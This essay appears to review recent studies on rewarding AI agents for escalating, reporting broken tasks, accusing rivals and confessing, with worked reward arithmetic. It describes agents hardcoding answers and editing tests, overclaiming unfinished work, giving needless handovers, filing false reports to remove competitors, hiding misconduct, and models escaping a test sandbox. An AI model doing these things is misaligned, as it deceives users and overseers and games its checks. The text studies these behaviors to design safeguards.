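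The telecom tasks come closer to measuring that. The customer makes a bad suggestion, which is to transfer them to a human agent if the correct solution involves no transfer, and to turn off international roaming otherwise. Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 92% to 66% and GPT 5.5 from 88% to 76%, while the other three models changed by less than four percentage points. Some models are therefore much easier than others to talk into a bad course of action, which in these tasks is probably often a needless transfer.

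In one telecom case, the agent tried several repairs for a phone that couldn't send picture messages, then transferred the customer when it had no other fixes to try. This transfer is easier to defend than the airline one because the agent had at least tried to solve the problem.

On average, the Gemini models recognized the problem with the suggestion in their private reasoning in 92% of conversations. In 23% to 34% of those cases, depending on the model, they failed to tell an ordinary customer about it. That rate fell to between 8% and 10% when the customer was pedantic and the instructions included a warning.

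None of this shows that a reward for transferring caused the behavior. The models may have learned to give in because human raters like agreement, which would make this closer to sycophancy than to gamed escalation. But if developers trained on a score that treats a transfer like a refusal, the score would not discourage the behavior.

### What a handover costs

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company. The experiment covered 647 customer-service workers and 680,676 chats on the shopping platform Taobao in August 2024. Alibaba randomly chose 302 of the workers to supervise an AI agent that handled standard requests. The other workers handled every chat themselves.

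The AI agent handled 11,069 chats, and workers took over in 65% of them. A separate monitoring program triggered most of these handovers, because the request was beyond the agent's abilities (a technical escalation) or because the customer seemed frustrated (an emotional escalation). Workers could also step in on their own.

Wang and colleagues matched each chat with a similar one that a person had handled from the start. The table shows the differences. Its percentages for chat length are converted from the paper's logarithmic estimates. The paper reports those estimates directly as percentages, so it gives, for example, 19% where the table gives 21%.

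| Type of chat | Share of AI chats | Length | Customer returned within 7 days | Rating, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation | 44% | +21% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Emotional escalation | 9% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Worker stepped in | 12% | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| No handover | 35% | −48% | no clear change | −0.86 |

For technical problems, a handover protected the customer but made the chat longer. Workers still had to send about ten messages after taking over. If an agent handed over a chat it could have finished, and the chat then went like a typical technical escalation, the chat would take about 2.3 times as long (1.21/0.52).

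Emotional escalations went worst. They tended to come late in the chat, when the customer was already annoyed. Workers then put in less effort, sending about nine messages instead of ten, asking for less information and offering fewer solutions. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers saw these chats as lost causes. Chats went better when a worker stepped in earlier, which suggests that timing matters.

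However, the types of chat were not randomly assigned. An annoyed customer would probably have given a low rating with or without a handover, and the matching can't account for what happened during the chat. Customers rated only a minority of chats, including 446 in the comparison for emotional escalations.

Needless handovers would also affect other customers. Workers who supervised the AI agent switched away less often from the chats that it couldn't handle. Those chats became about 2% shorter, and their ratings rose by 0.09 points. If the agent handed over more of its own chats, workers would have less attention for the others, and some of this gain would probably disappear.

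Alibaba's agent didn't learn from a reward for handing chats over, so this isn't a case of gaming, but the results show how much the choice of reward would matter. Chats without a handover were the shortest, yet customers rated them 0.86 points lower, while technical escalations had normal ratings. An agent trained to raise ratings might learn to hand over chats it could resolve, and one trained to shorten chats might learn to keep customers who need a person. A reward based on return visits would favor neither behavior, since the rate of return visits barely changed in either group.

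### Rewards for keeping customers away from staff

Staff are expensive, so a company may reward its customer-service bot for each conversation that ends without a transfer to a person. This incentive is the opposite of the antibiotic bonus, because it rewards the bot for keeping customers it can't help.

Suppose a solved problem is worth 1, staff solve 90% of problems, and their time costs 0.2 per conversation. A handover is then worth 0.7, so the bot should keep a problem if its chance of solving it is above 70%. The table shows what the bot would learn under three rewards.

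| Reward | Bot solves 40% of such problems | Bot solves 80% of such problems |
|---|---|---|
| Problem solved by anyone, minus staff cost | Hand over (0.7 against 0.4) | Keep (0.8 against 0.7) |
| Problem solved by anyone | Hand over (0.9 against 0.4) | Hand over (0.9 against 0.8) |
| Conversation ends without staff | Keep (1 against 0) | Keep (1 against 0) |

The bot hands over too many conversations when its reward leaves out the cost of staff time, and too few when it is rewarded for avoiding staff. Only the reward in the top row gets both cases right, because it counts the final result of every conversation, whoever finished it, and subtracts the cost of any handover.

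The reward in the bottom row also gives the bot no reason to solve the customer's problem, because the bot gets the same reward whether the customer gives up in frustration or leaves satisfied. Even a small penalty for each handover could make the bot wait too long, and the Taobao results suggest that late handovers of annoyed customers go badly.

A company could lower a bot's score when a customer comes back about the same problem, which Alibaba already tracks over seven days. This would catch some of the customers the bot failed to help, but not those who gave up for good. Return visits are also common after ordinary service, since 43% of all the chats in the experiment led to one. The company would therefore need to compare the bot's chats with similar ones that staff had handled, as in Wang and colleagues' matching, before treating a return visit as evidence that the bot should have handed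 the customer over.

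## Coding agents that can report a broken task

A coding agent usually gets a description of a bug or feature and tests its code must pass. If one of the tests is wrong, a correct solution can fail. The agent can keep trying, tell someone, or cheat, for instance by editing the test or writing code that returns the expected answer only for the test's input. Developers have started to offer agents a way to report such tasks because many agents otherwise cheat.

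*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured this with 349 software problems, adding tests that contradicted the existing ones so that an agent could pass only by cheating. The instructions told agents to stop and explain if they found a flawed test, but GPT-5 still cheated on 54% of the problems. When agents could also end the run by flagging the problem for a person, GPT-5's rate fell to 9%, and the rate of o3, an older OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. The option also slightly lowered performance on the original, solvable problems.

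Training may explain why agents rarely report problems unprompted. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents commonly give misleading accounts of unfinished work. One explanation it offers is that graders can't reliably tell finished work from work an agent only claims to have finished, so an honest report of partial work may score below a false claim of success.

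Faulty tasks also occur in ordinary training. *LEGO-RL* (2026), a paper on a system for training coding agents, found that the grader itself applied the reference solution in 2.5% of cases. Some projects also failed to build, and the system now reports this as a setup failure instead of giving the agent a reward of zero. Before the developers added defenses, agents edited test files in 2.4% to 19.4% of cases.

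### A reporting tool and a written policy

The most direct test of a reporting channel is *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026). Gomez ran eight recent models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on nine competitive programming problems with known defects in their tests. Most of these problems have several valid answers, but the checker accepts only one. So unlike the problems in *ImpossibleBench*, these have correct solutions, but the tests may reject them.

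Gomez tested agents with and without a tool for sending a report to a human reviewer, and with and without a written policy forbidding them to hardcode answers or tamper with tests. In the report, the agent describes the problem, what it tried and what the reviewer should do. Each model attempted each problem five times under each of the four combinations, which gives 360 runs per combination. A run counted as cheating if the agent hardcoded an answer or changed a test file.

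| | Runs with cheating | Runs with a report | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% | – | 50.6% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% | 16.4% | 53.6% |
| Written policy | 9.7% | – | 53.1% |
| Both | 5.3% | 26.4% | 52.5% |

With both the tool and the policy document, six of the eight models never cheated, and the two Gemini models accounted for all remaining cheating. A short instruction against reward hacking, without either, lowered the cheating rate only to 16.9%.

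How much the tool adds to the policy depends on what counts as cheating. Agents edited a test file in 95 runs, and in 70 of those they also submitted a correct solution. Some of these agents may only have repaired a broken test, which the baseline instructions didn't forbid. If those 70 runs don't count as cheating, the four cheating rates fall to 15.3%, 10.6%, 4.7% and 3.6%. Agents then cheated in 17 of 360 runs with the policy alone and 13 of 360 with both the policy and the tool, a difference of only four runs.

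Some of the improvement also happened without any reports. Gemini 3.5 Flash cheated least when it had both the tool and the policy, but it never used the tool in those runs. With the tool alone, it cheated slightly more than at baseline (29% compared with 24%).

Part of the effect may come from the wording of the instructions, which described escalation as a normal part of responsible work and always better than gaming the tests. The version with both the tool and the policy added that escalating a task doesn't count as failing it. Gomez acknowledges that this wording mixes the effect of having a tool with the effect of being told to use it, and suggests testing a neutral description.

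### Were the reports a way of giving up?

A model that used the tool to avoid hard problems would probably write vague reports and solve fewer problems. Gomez found little sign of either. Of 154 reports, 153 named the real defect. A report counted only if the fault it described was on a list of confirmed defects, so a general complaint about the tests wasn't enough.

Some reports involved a lot of work. In one, Claude Fable 5 explained that the checker accepted only one particular output although the problem allowed many. It had confirmed its own solution by brute force for every input up to 2,000. It also pointed out that one expected answer contained the contest date, which no algorithm could derive, and described a checker that would accept any valid answer.

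The solve rate was 1.9 percentage points higher with both the tool and the policy than with neither (95% confidence interval −5.4 to +9.2), so a large fall is unlikely, but a small one is possible.

Gemini 3.1 Pro used the tool most, in 24 of its 45 runs with both. It produced a correct solution in 10 of those 24 runs and in 14of the 21 runs without a report. It may have reported the problems it found harder, since its total number of correct solutions barely changed, from 25 at baseline to 24 with both. Its runs with a report were longer than those without, but this doesn't show that its overall effort stayed the same, because its average run fell from 85 messages at baseline to 62 with both. That drop may mean it wasted less time on a faulty checker.

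The experiment has a larger gap, which is that agents never had the tool on a problem with sound tests. Gomez ran nine sound problems as a control, but only with neither the tool nor the policy. All the other problems had a defect, so no report could be a false alarm about whether one existed. On one problem, the defect never changed a verdict, so a report could be accurate even though nothing had prevented the agent from passing. (Gomez also writes that some of Gemini 3.1 Pro's reports concerned problems with no known defect, but this conflicts with the paper's own list of defects and with the model's record of 43 accurate reports out of 43.)

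The results show that current models can describe real defects very accurately. They can't show how often a model would report a sound task, or what it would learn from a reward for reporting, because Gomez didn't train any models. The agents also worked alone, so they had no competitors to accuse falsely.

### Stopping when the environment is blocked

*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) did include sound tasks. The researchers took 102 solvable bug-fixing tasks from ten Python projects and added 12 kinds of fault. Six are lasting barriers that the agent can't remove, such as source code it has no permission to change. Two are temporary and disappear if the agent tries again. Three prevent testing but still allow useful edits, and in the last one the reported bug has already been fixed. Eight models attempted the tasks with and without an "escalate to human" tool,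 in 19,371 runs of up to 80 steps each.

For each run, a program found the step at which the agent had seen enough to know it needed outside help. For example, if the source folder was locked, the agent had to see both a refused edit and evidence of who owned the folder. On tasks with lasting barriers, agents reached this point after an average of 7.5 steps, then made 39 more tool calls without the escalation tool and about 18 with it. With the tool, the share of runs that used up all their steps fell from 34.0% to 6.7%, and the share with unsafe requests, such as guessing passwords or disabling tests, fell from 3.9% to 0.7%.

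The tool made this difference even though agents could already stop honestly by ending the run and marking their work as unverified. The table shows each model's results without and with the tool. Most of the figures with the tool are calculated from the changes Chen and colleagues report.

| Model | Filed a report (lasting barriers) | Used all steps (lasting barriers) | Calls after enough evidence (lasting barriers) | Successful repairs (temporary faults) |
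|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91% | 0% → 0% | 11 → 4 | 71% → 68% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 0% → 0% | 10 → 2 | 70% → 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 40.5% → 0.5% | 56 → 14 | 68% → 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 82% | 48.8% → 12.2% | 60 → 29 | 61% → 62% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69% | 90.4% → 25.8% | 66 → 36 | 59% → 59% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 82% | 87.1% → 13.8% | 68 → 23 | 58% → 58% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 49% | 0.6% → 0.4% | 22 → 18 | 56% → 53% |
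| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 20% | 0.6% → 0% | 15 → 14 | 42% → 46% |

The tool helped Haiku and Kimi the most because they had almost never stopped on their own. The Qwen models usually ended their runs by marking the work as unverified, and the tool changed their behavior little.

The tool's drawback appeared on temporary faults. In one of these, the environment rejects two calls and then works normally. In ten runs with the tool, nine by GPT-5.6 Terra and one by Kimi, the agent handed over the task without writing any code. Terra's repair rate across both temporary faults fell by 6.4 percentage points, or 13 repairs out of 204. At its usual success rate, Terra would have completed about six of the nine tasks it handed over, so early handovers explain roughly half of the fall, and the rest may be chance.

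Those handovers look like gamed escalation, since trying again would often have served the user better. But Chen and colleagues trained no models, so their experiment can't show whether a reward for escalating caused the handovers. There is also no sign that models generally gave up on sound tasks. On the 102 unmodified tasks, success rates rose by 0.5 percentage points on average, with changes for individual models ranging from −3.9 to +3.9 points.

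The tool didn't help when the reported bug had already been fixed. Agents responded correctly in 11% of those runs without the tool and 12% with it. Their instructions were to use it for persistent infrastructure problems, so they may not have seen it as a way to report a mistake in the task itself.

In a separate test with Qwen3-Coder 30B, Chen and colleagues added a program that reminded the agent to review its options once the evidence pointed to a barrier. When the agent escalated, a script removed the barrier and let the agent continue. The reminders raised the escalation rate from 16% to 43% and the share of successful repairs from 8% to 22%. The success rate on unmodified tasks stayed at about 50%.

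In the main experiment, an AI judge rated 74% of the reports about lasting barriers as sufficient for the person taking over to act on. Almost all of these reports described the barrier fully, but 36% gave incomplete information about what the agent had already changed or tested. The judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, gave its own reports the highest ratings, although it didn't know which model had written them.

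### Tests that an agent can pass by always stopping

Tests made up only of impossible tasks can't detect needless reports. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, made tasks impossible by removing the tools that every successful run had used. The nine models wrongly continued on 23.5% (GPT-5.5) to 73.9% (Qwen3.5-9B) of these tasks. An agent that always stopped would score 0%, the best possible rate.

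When Cheng and colleagues split the work between a planning agent and an agent that carries out the plan, the average rate of wrongly continuing fell from 54.6% to 17.5%. That could reflect better judgment or just a greater readiness to stop, so the rate has to be read together with success on solvable tasks.

*Agentic Abstention*, a June 2026 benchmark by Luo, Wen and Wang, also tests whether agents stop when a task can't be completed. Gomez reports that most of the 13 models tested had an average abstention recall below 50%, meaning they stopped in fewer than half of the cases where they should have. They were even less likely to stop as soon as the evidence justified it. Recall has the same weakness, because an agent that always stops would score 100%.

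*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by testing tasks in pairs. Each of its 263 pairs contains a task the agent should complete and one on which it should refuse or ask for clarification, and the two differ by a single change to the request, the tools or the environment. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so always acting and always refusing both score 0%. An agent that ignored the content and acted at random with probability a would get both right with probability a(1 − a), which is at most 25%.

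The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and 13 scored below 50%. Some agents recognized the problem too late. For example, an agent asked to cancel a flight and book another might cancel the first before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Liu and colleagues count this as a failure even if the agent then explains the problem, because the user no longer has a flight.

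### A reward for reporting broken tasks

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing cybersecurity tests broke out of their isolated environment and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 2026) lists difficult tasks without a safe exit as one of the causes. It says OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that reward models for correctly identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely when necessary. The post doesn't say how large these rewards are, explain how the graders check a model's claim, or include results from training with these graders.

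The word "correctly" matters here because an agent can exploit a reward for unchecked reports. Suppose an agent solves a certain kind of task 40% of the time and earns 1 for a solution and 0 for a failure, so an attempt is worth 0.4 on average. If reporting a task as broken earns 0.5 and nobody checks the report, the agent does better by reporting every task without reading it. This is Bottman and Oblomkov's choice between a sure reward and an attempt, with a ratio of 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. The user gets false reports about tasks that the agent would have solved 40% of the time.

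Setting the reward for a report below 0.4 would fix this example, but the agent might then prefer cheating on tasks that really are broken. If an edited test escapes detection 45% of the time, cheating on a broken task has an expected reward of 0.45. The reward for a report would have to be above 0.45 to compete with cheating and below 0.4 to keep the agent working on sound tasks, so no single reward for unchecked reports can do both.

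Catching more of the cheating makes the problem easier. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a judge that examines code during training after it passes its tests. Code that the judge classifies as a successful hack gets no reward. If the chance of a hack escaping detection dropped to 20%, any reward for reporting between 0.2 and 0.4 would work in the example above. Rewards in that range still wouldn't work for sound tasks that the agent solves less than 20% of the time.

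### Checking reports and penalizing false ones

A designer who checks reports can reward only the true ones. Suppose the check is always right and a true report earns a reward of 0.5. The agent often can't be certain that a task is broken, so let d be the probability of a defect given what the agent has seen. The expected reward for reporting is 0.5d. An honest attempt fails if the task is broken, so its expected reward is 0.4(1 − d). Reporting has the higher expected reward when d is above about 0.44.

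A designer can also subtract a penalty f for a false report. If the agent solves sound tasks with probability p and a true report earns b, reporting pays when

d > (p + f) / (p + f + b).

The table shows how likely a defect has to be before reporting pays, with b = 0.5.

| Rule for reports | Agent solves 40% of sound tasks | Agent solves 5% of sound tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Every report earns 0.5 | 0% | 0% |
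| Only true reports earn 0.5 | 44% | 9% |
| False reports also lose 0.5 | 64% | 52% |
| False reports also lose 1 | 74% | 68% |

Checking reports without penalizing false ones works fairly well when the agent has a good chance of solving the task. On very hard tasks, the agent loses almost nothing by reporting, so it gains from doing so even when a defect is unlikely. At the 9% threshold, ten out of eleven reports would be false, and someone would have to investigate each one. Even a moderate penalty for false reports largely removes this incentive.

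The less reliable the checker is, the smaller the penalty for a rejected report has to be. Suppose that an accepted report earns 0.5 and the checker wrongly rejects 40% of true reports. With a penalty of 0.5, a true report is worth 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.1 on average. With a penalty of 1 it is worth −0.1, so the agent would do better to say nothing even when it is sure that the task is broken, and it might go back to cheating.

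Gomez came closest to testing such a check, but used it to measure the accuracy of reports after each run, not as a reward. The grader also had a list of confirmed defects, which a developer training on thousands of new tasks wouldn't have. The developer could instead look at other attempts at the same task. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes judges that investigated tasks on which every attempt had failed and tried to determine whether the task was just hard or had unclear requirements, a broken environment or a faulty grader. The developers used these findings to diagnose problems with their tasks. The same judges could in principle check an agent's report, though the document doesn't describe this use.

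Any check of a report that a task is broken should use a fresh copy of the task. Otherwise, an agent that can edit files could delete one that the tests need and then truthfully report that it is missing. Some training systems already separate the agent's workspace from the grader to prevent cheating. Beam's developers tested submitted code in a separate environment, and *LEGO-RL* withholds the tests until grading and reverses any changes the agent made to them. The same separation should work for checking reports, but neither source tests that.

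### Mixing in tasks known to be solvable

Checking every report may be impractical. A designer can instead include some tasks that are known to be solvable and give no reward for reporting those, while still giving 0.5 for unchecked reports on the rest. Suppose these known-solvable tasks make up a share k of the total, the agent can't recognize them, and it solves 40% of all tasks when it attempts them. Reporting every task then gives an average reward of 0.5(1 − k), which is less than the 0.4 from attempting every task if k is above 20%. If reporting a known-solvable task also carries a penalty of 0.5, k only needs to be above 10%.

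The weak point is the assumption that the agent can't recognize these tasks. Developers often know that a task is solvable because an earlier model solved it, so the known tasks tend to be easier than the others. If the agent solves 80% of the known tasks and 20% of the rest, it can earn more reward by trying the tasks that look easy and reporting the ones that look hard. The known tasks should therefore include hard ones, perhaps with solutions written by people. Matched pairs like those in *AgentAbstain* would be even better, because the difficulty of a task then reveals little about whether it is broken.

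The labels also need to be accurate. People checked a sample of the tasks that Cheng and colleagues had tried to make impossible, and confirmed that about 94% were impossible. Training on such a set would sometimes reward an agent for stopping on a task it could have completed.

The studies by Zhong, Chen and their colleagues used solvable tasks to measure the downsides of giving coding agents a reporting option, but they didn't train agents on a mix of solvable and broken tasks. Earlier experiments that mixed unanswerable questions into the training of maths models and search agents suggest that the outcome of such training would depend heavily on the starting model.

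### Training agents to ask for help

There is some direct evidence that training can improve an agent's judgment about when to involve a person. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with a reward for asking a person for help. The reward is based on an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of requests that were needed) with recall (the share of needed requests that the agent made). If P is precision and R is recall, the score is

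F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Asking about everything gives high recall but low precision, so it scores badly. If an agent makes ten requests and only two are needed, its precision is 0.2 and its score is 0.33, even with perfect recall. Because this score is hard to train on directly, the developers gave the agent feedback on each request and added a condition that prevents it from making no requests at all.

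Both precision and recall improved on tasks that the agents hadn't seen in training, and task success tended to improve too. Agents trained only on database queries also became better at asking for help with software engineering, and vice versa. Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing a reward that discourages needless reports. The rise in precision is encouraging, because an agent that had learned to ask just to earn the reward would have become less precise.

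Asking for help is harder to game than reporting a task as broken, because an agent that asks a question still has to finish the task after it gets an answer. If a report ends the run and earns a reward, the agent can report a solvable task as broken to avoid the work.

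## Agents that file false reports, and models paid to confess

An agent can gain by reporting another agent, as well as a broken task, because the report may remove a competitor. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated environments in which agents compete for reward and can report each other for breaking rules. In the simplest version, any report removes its target for good, and nobody checks whether the report is true.

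### Reporting rivals to get rid of them

The simulations lasted up to 15 rounds and used three environments:

- In the social environment, 16 to 64 agents each advertise a product on a social network. Every round, 64 simulated users vote for their favorite post, and an agent's reward is its number of votes.
- In the chatbot environment, agents compete in pairs to answer the same user request. Five simulated users pick the better answer, and the winner earns 1.
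- In the fishing environment, 4 to 20 agents share a lake and earn a point for each fish they catch. The fish population regrows, but overfishing can destroy it for everyone.

The incentive to lie is easiest to see in the social environment. If all 64 users vote, the 16 agents average 4 votes each. Removing one agent raises the others' average to about 4.3 in every later round, and an agent loses nothing by filing a report.

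Half of the agents were bad actors. Ye and Steinhardt made some by fine-tuning Qwen3-Next-80B, an open model, on 20,000 examples of bad advice and insecure code, none of which involved reporting. In those runs, they trained the well-behaved agents on the same amount of good advice and secure code. Other bad actors got one of three prompts. The first told them to win at all costs, the second also hinted that the enforcement system could remove rivals, and the third explicitly told them to use reports to remove rivals. Each setting had eight runs.

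In the social and chatbot environments, the fine-tuned bad agents mostly filed false reports. One wrote that it would report a competing advertiser because "it's always good to eliminate competition." The system removed well-behaved agents almost as fast as it removed rule-breakers.

In the fishing environment, the same kind of agent reported mostly real violations. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that the reports were strategic in all three environments. An advertiser gains from removing any rival, honest or not, but a fisher gains most from removing those who overfish, and overfishing breaks the rules. The prompted agents were less selective, and their reports eliminated most of the fishers within three rounds even when the agents were told only to win at all costs.

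The count of false reports is probably somewhat too high. A report counted as false if GPT-5-mini found no violation by the target, but that judge missed 20% to 24% of the rule-breakers that a more expensive judge identified. The chatbot prompt also told every agent to consider its leaderboard position and whether to report its last opponent. That instruction can't explain why bad agents lied more than good ones, but it may have given agents the idea of filing false reports.

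These agents saw their scores and adjusted within the simulation, but they were not trained on the rewards for competing. The experiment therefore shows that agents already exploit this incentive, but not what training on it would produce. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar case without accusations. An agent that told a partner what different targets were worth gave false values in 72 of 128 reports, usually off by one point, and so kept better targets for itself.

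### Making false reports costly

One fix is to check each report before acting on it. In the version called Checked, a very small model (Qwen3-0.6B) reads the rules, the reporter's reason and the target's last three rounds of actions, and the system removes the target only if the model finds a clear violation. But an agent whose false report fails the check can file another in the next round.

A harsher version, Backfire, removes the reporter when its report fails the check. This works well against agents that lie constantly, but it can also remove an honest agent over a single mistake by the agent or the checker.

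The mechanism that Ye and Steinhardt favor, EscRepVote, instead makes an agent's reports count for less after each false one:

1. Every agent starts with a reputation of 2/3.
2. When an agent reports someone, the system adds the reporter's reputation to the target's suspicion score.
3. Once the suspicion score reaches 2/3, the small model checks the target. A single report from a new agent is enough to trigger this.
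4. If the check confirms a violation, the system removes the target. Either way, it updates the reputation of everyone who contributed a report and resets the suspicion score.

An agent with v confirmed reports and f rejected ones has a reputation of

(2 + v) / (3 + v + 3 × (1 + 2 + … + f)).

The first rejected report adds 3 to the denominator, the second adds 6 and the third adds 9. A simpler version, RepVote, adds 1 for each rejected report. The table shows the effect on an agent with no confirmed reports.

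| Rejected reports | Reputation, RepVote | Reputation, EscRepVote | Confirmed reports needed to get back to 2/3 (RepVote / EscRepVote) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 2 / 6 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 4 / 18 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 6 / 36 |

The escalating penalty targets agents that mix true and false reports to stay credible. Under RepVote, such an agent could file 100 false reports out of 300 and still end with a reputation of at least 2/3. With a fixed penalty of 3 it could file 42, and with EscRepVote only 9. It could still build up a good record first and then use it to get a few important lies believed.

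Ye and Steinhardt compared the mechanisms by tracking the share of rule-breakers and the share of compliant agents that each one removed over time. They converted these shares into a score where random removal gets 1 and higher is better. The last column of the table gives each mechanism's lowest score across all 12 combinations of environment and bad actor.

| Mechanism | Social, fine-tuned | Chatbot, fine-tuned | Fishing, fine-tuned | Worst of 12 |
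|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every report removes its target | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings, and in eight of them it used less computation on checks than Checked did. Backfire did better when the prompt told agents to abuse reporting, scoring 6.83 against 1.83 in the chatbot environment with the most explicit prompt. EscRepVote would still be safer for a platform that doesn't know how its agents might lie.

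Small gaps between scores mean little. In a separate test of the penalty size with four runs per setting, EscRepVote scored 3.40 in the first column instead of 2.76. In another setting, penalties of 1, 3, 5 and 7 gave scores of 4.43, 3.13, 6.61 and 3.64, and this variation looks like noise.

These scores measure which agents the system removed, so they don't show whether agents told fewer lies or whether honest agents lost influence. Honest agents can lose influence because a wrongly rejected report lowers an agent's reputation from 0.67 to 0.33, and its next report can no longer trigger a check alone. Checkers do wrongly reject some honest reports. In *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026), a small study of how models judge a reporter from a verified record, three large models reliably lowered their trust after a failed check but didn't reliably raise it after a passed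 one.

The simulations also leave out much of what a real platform would face. Every agent is either a good or a bad type, and half are bad. None tries to deceive the checker directly, though a sophisticated liar surely would.

### Paying a model to confess

A model can also report on itself. Without a reason to do so, it often doesn't, even when it has noticed the problem. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave agents small coding tasks in which one test contradicted the specification. GPT-5.6, Qwen and DeepSeek models cheated in 65% to 86% of runs. They clearly disclosed the conflict in only 27%, although their reasoning recognized it in 95%. (Two Claude models never cheated.)

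As a remedy, OpenAI proposes rewarding the admission separately from the answer. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar, Chen and colleagues trained GPT-5 Thinking to write a confession after its answer when asked. The confession states whether the model followed its instructions and policies. A second model judges the confession, which is rewarded only for honesty. Neither admitting to a cheat nor denying it changes the reward for the answer.

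The tests used tasks unlike those in training and covered invented facts, ignored instructions, scheming and reward hacking. On average, the model misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of all cases. The share of misconduct it hid depends on how often it misbehaved: about 9% if it misbehaved in half the cases, but 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth. The 4.4% figure also excludes false confessions, which need a separate count. Training made confessions only modestly more honest, so much of that honesty was there already.

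Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) did count false confessions in *Spilling the Beans*, and they trained the model on worked examples instead of with a reward. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which it answered a school-level question, wrongly in half of them, and then truthfully said whether its answer was right. They then gave the original and fine-tuned models long tasks with a secret objective, such as getting a user's email address, and told them to keep it confidential. When asked directly, the original model always denied having a secret objective. The fine-tuned model nearly always admitted it, with an F1 score of 0.98, and falsely confessed in at most 1% of runs without one.

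The model admitted to the objective whether or not it had achieved it, so it was confessing what it had been told to do. It also pursued the objective as successfully as before, so learning to confess didn't improve its behavior.

### Confessing too much, or misbehaving in order to confess

A model gains by confessing to something it didn't do if the judge accepts false confessions too often. Suppose the judge gives 1 point to every true statement, but also to 60% of false confessions and 10% of false denials. If d is the probability that the model broke a rule, given the information it has, confessing earns d + 0.6(1 − d) on average and denying earns (1 − d) + 0.1d. Confessing earns more when d is above 31%, whereas with a perfect judge the threshold is 50%. Swapping the two error rates raises the threshold to 69%, so the model hides more violations. The code models that Bottman and Oblomkov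 trained raised false alarms for a similar reason when the reward for "buggy" was too high.

Models can over-report their own misconduct when they get credit for any report, accurate or not. In *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) gave four models tools for reporting themselves to an AI or human monitor, in 150 cases designed to tempt them into sycophancy, reward hacking or bias. When reporting was optional, the models filed about 16 reports for every 100 cases that called for one. When the prompt said that their evaluation depended on using a tool at least once, they filed about 147. Roughly a third of those reports were therefore surplus, either because nothing had gone wrong or because the model had already reported the same thing. The incentive was only stated in the prompt, and a training reward would probably have a stronger effect.

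The reports also understated severity. In Golchin and Wetter's breakdown, an outside judge rated 478 of the reported cases as medium or high severity, but the models labeled 474 of those as low. Golchin and Wetter therefore overstate slightly when they write that models never reported serious misconduct. The models also tended to choose the AI monitor or a "junior" human over a "senior" or "lead" one. A reward for confessing should therefore cover how serious the misconduct was, and the model shouldn't choose who checks its report.

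Misbehaving in order to confess is a version of answering wrongly on purpose to earn a confidence reward, which models have done. After an honest attempt, a model may be unsure whether it followed every instruction, so its confession might be accurate only 80% of the time, whereas a confession to a blatant violation can be accurate every time. If a developer trained the model on the sum of the task and confession rewards, the violation would gain 0.2 points from the confession, which would increase the total whenever the violation lowered the task reward by less than that.

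Keeping the rewards separate removes this incentive, as long as the confession's reward is used to train only the confession. The same network still writes both the answer and the confession, so habits could spread from one to the other. Li and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from a model they deliberately trained to make errors and then admit them. When prompted to reason step by step, the model didn't score significantly lower on three hard benchmarks. But when a user's request conflicted with the developer's instructions, it followed the developer 61% of the time, down from 72%, and they traced the drop to the training on false answers.

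### Checking a report about someone else or about oneself

The best evidence for checking an accusation is the target's behavior, which the accuser doesn't control. The checker can read the post or chat reply itself and ignore how convincing the report sounds. It also shouldn't know whose work it is reading. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), all ten judges scored work labeled as their own higher than work labeled as another model's, and six both raised scores for work labeled as their own and lowered scores for work labeled as another model's. A model checking a report on a competitor could therefore judge the competitor too harshly.

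The same bias makes a model too lenient when it judges its own confession. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models rate their own earlier outputs more favorably than identical outputs attributed to another model, so a model shouldn't grade its own confessions. The judge also needs evidence beyond the confession. *RAILS* (2026) tested nine judges on 30 pairs of identically worded self-reports, one about sound work and one about defective work. No judge cleared the honest reports more often than the false ones, which was inevitable because the texts were the same. The judges that never cleared a report about defective work also refused to clear the honest ones.

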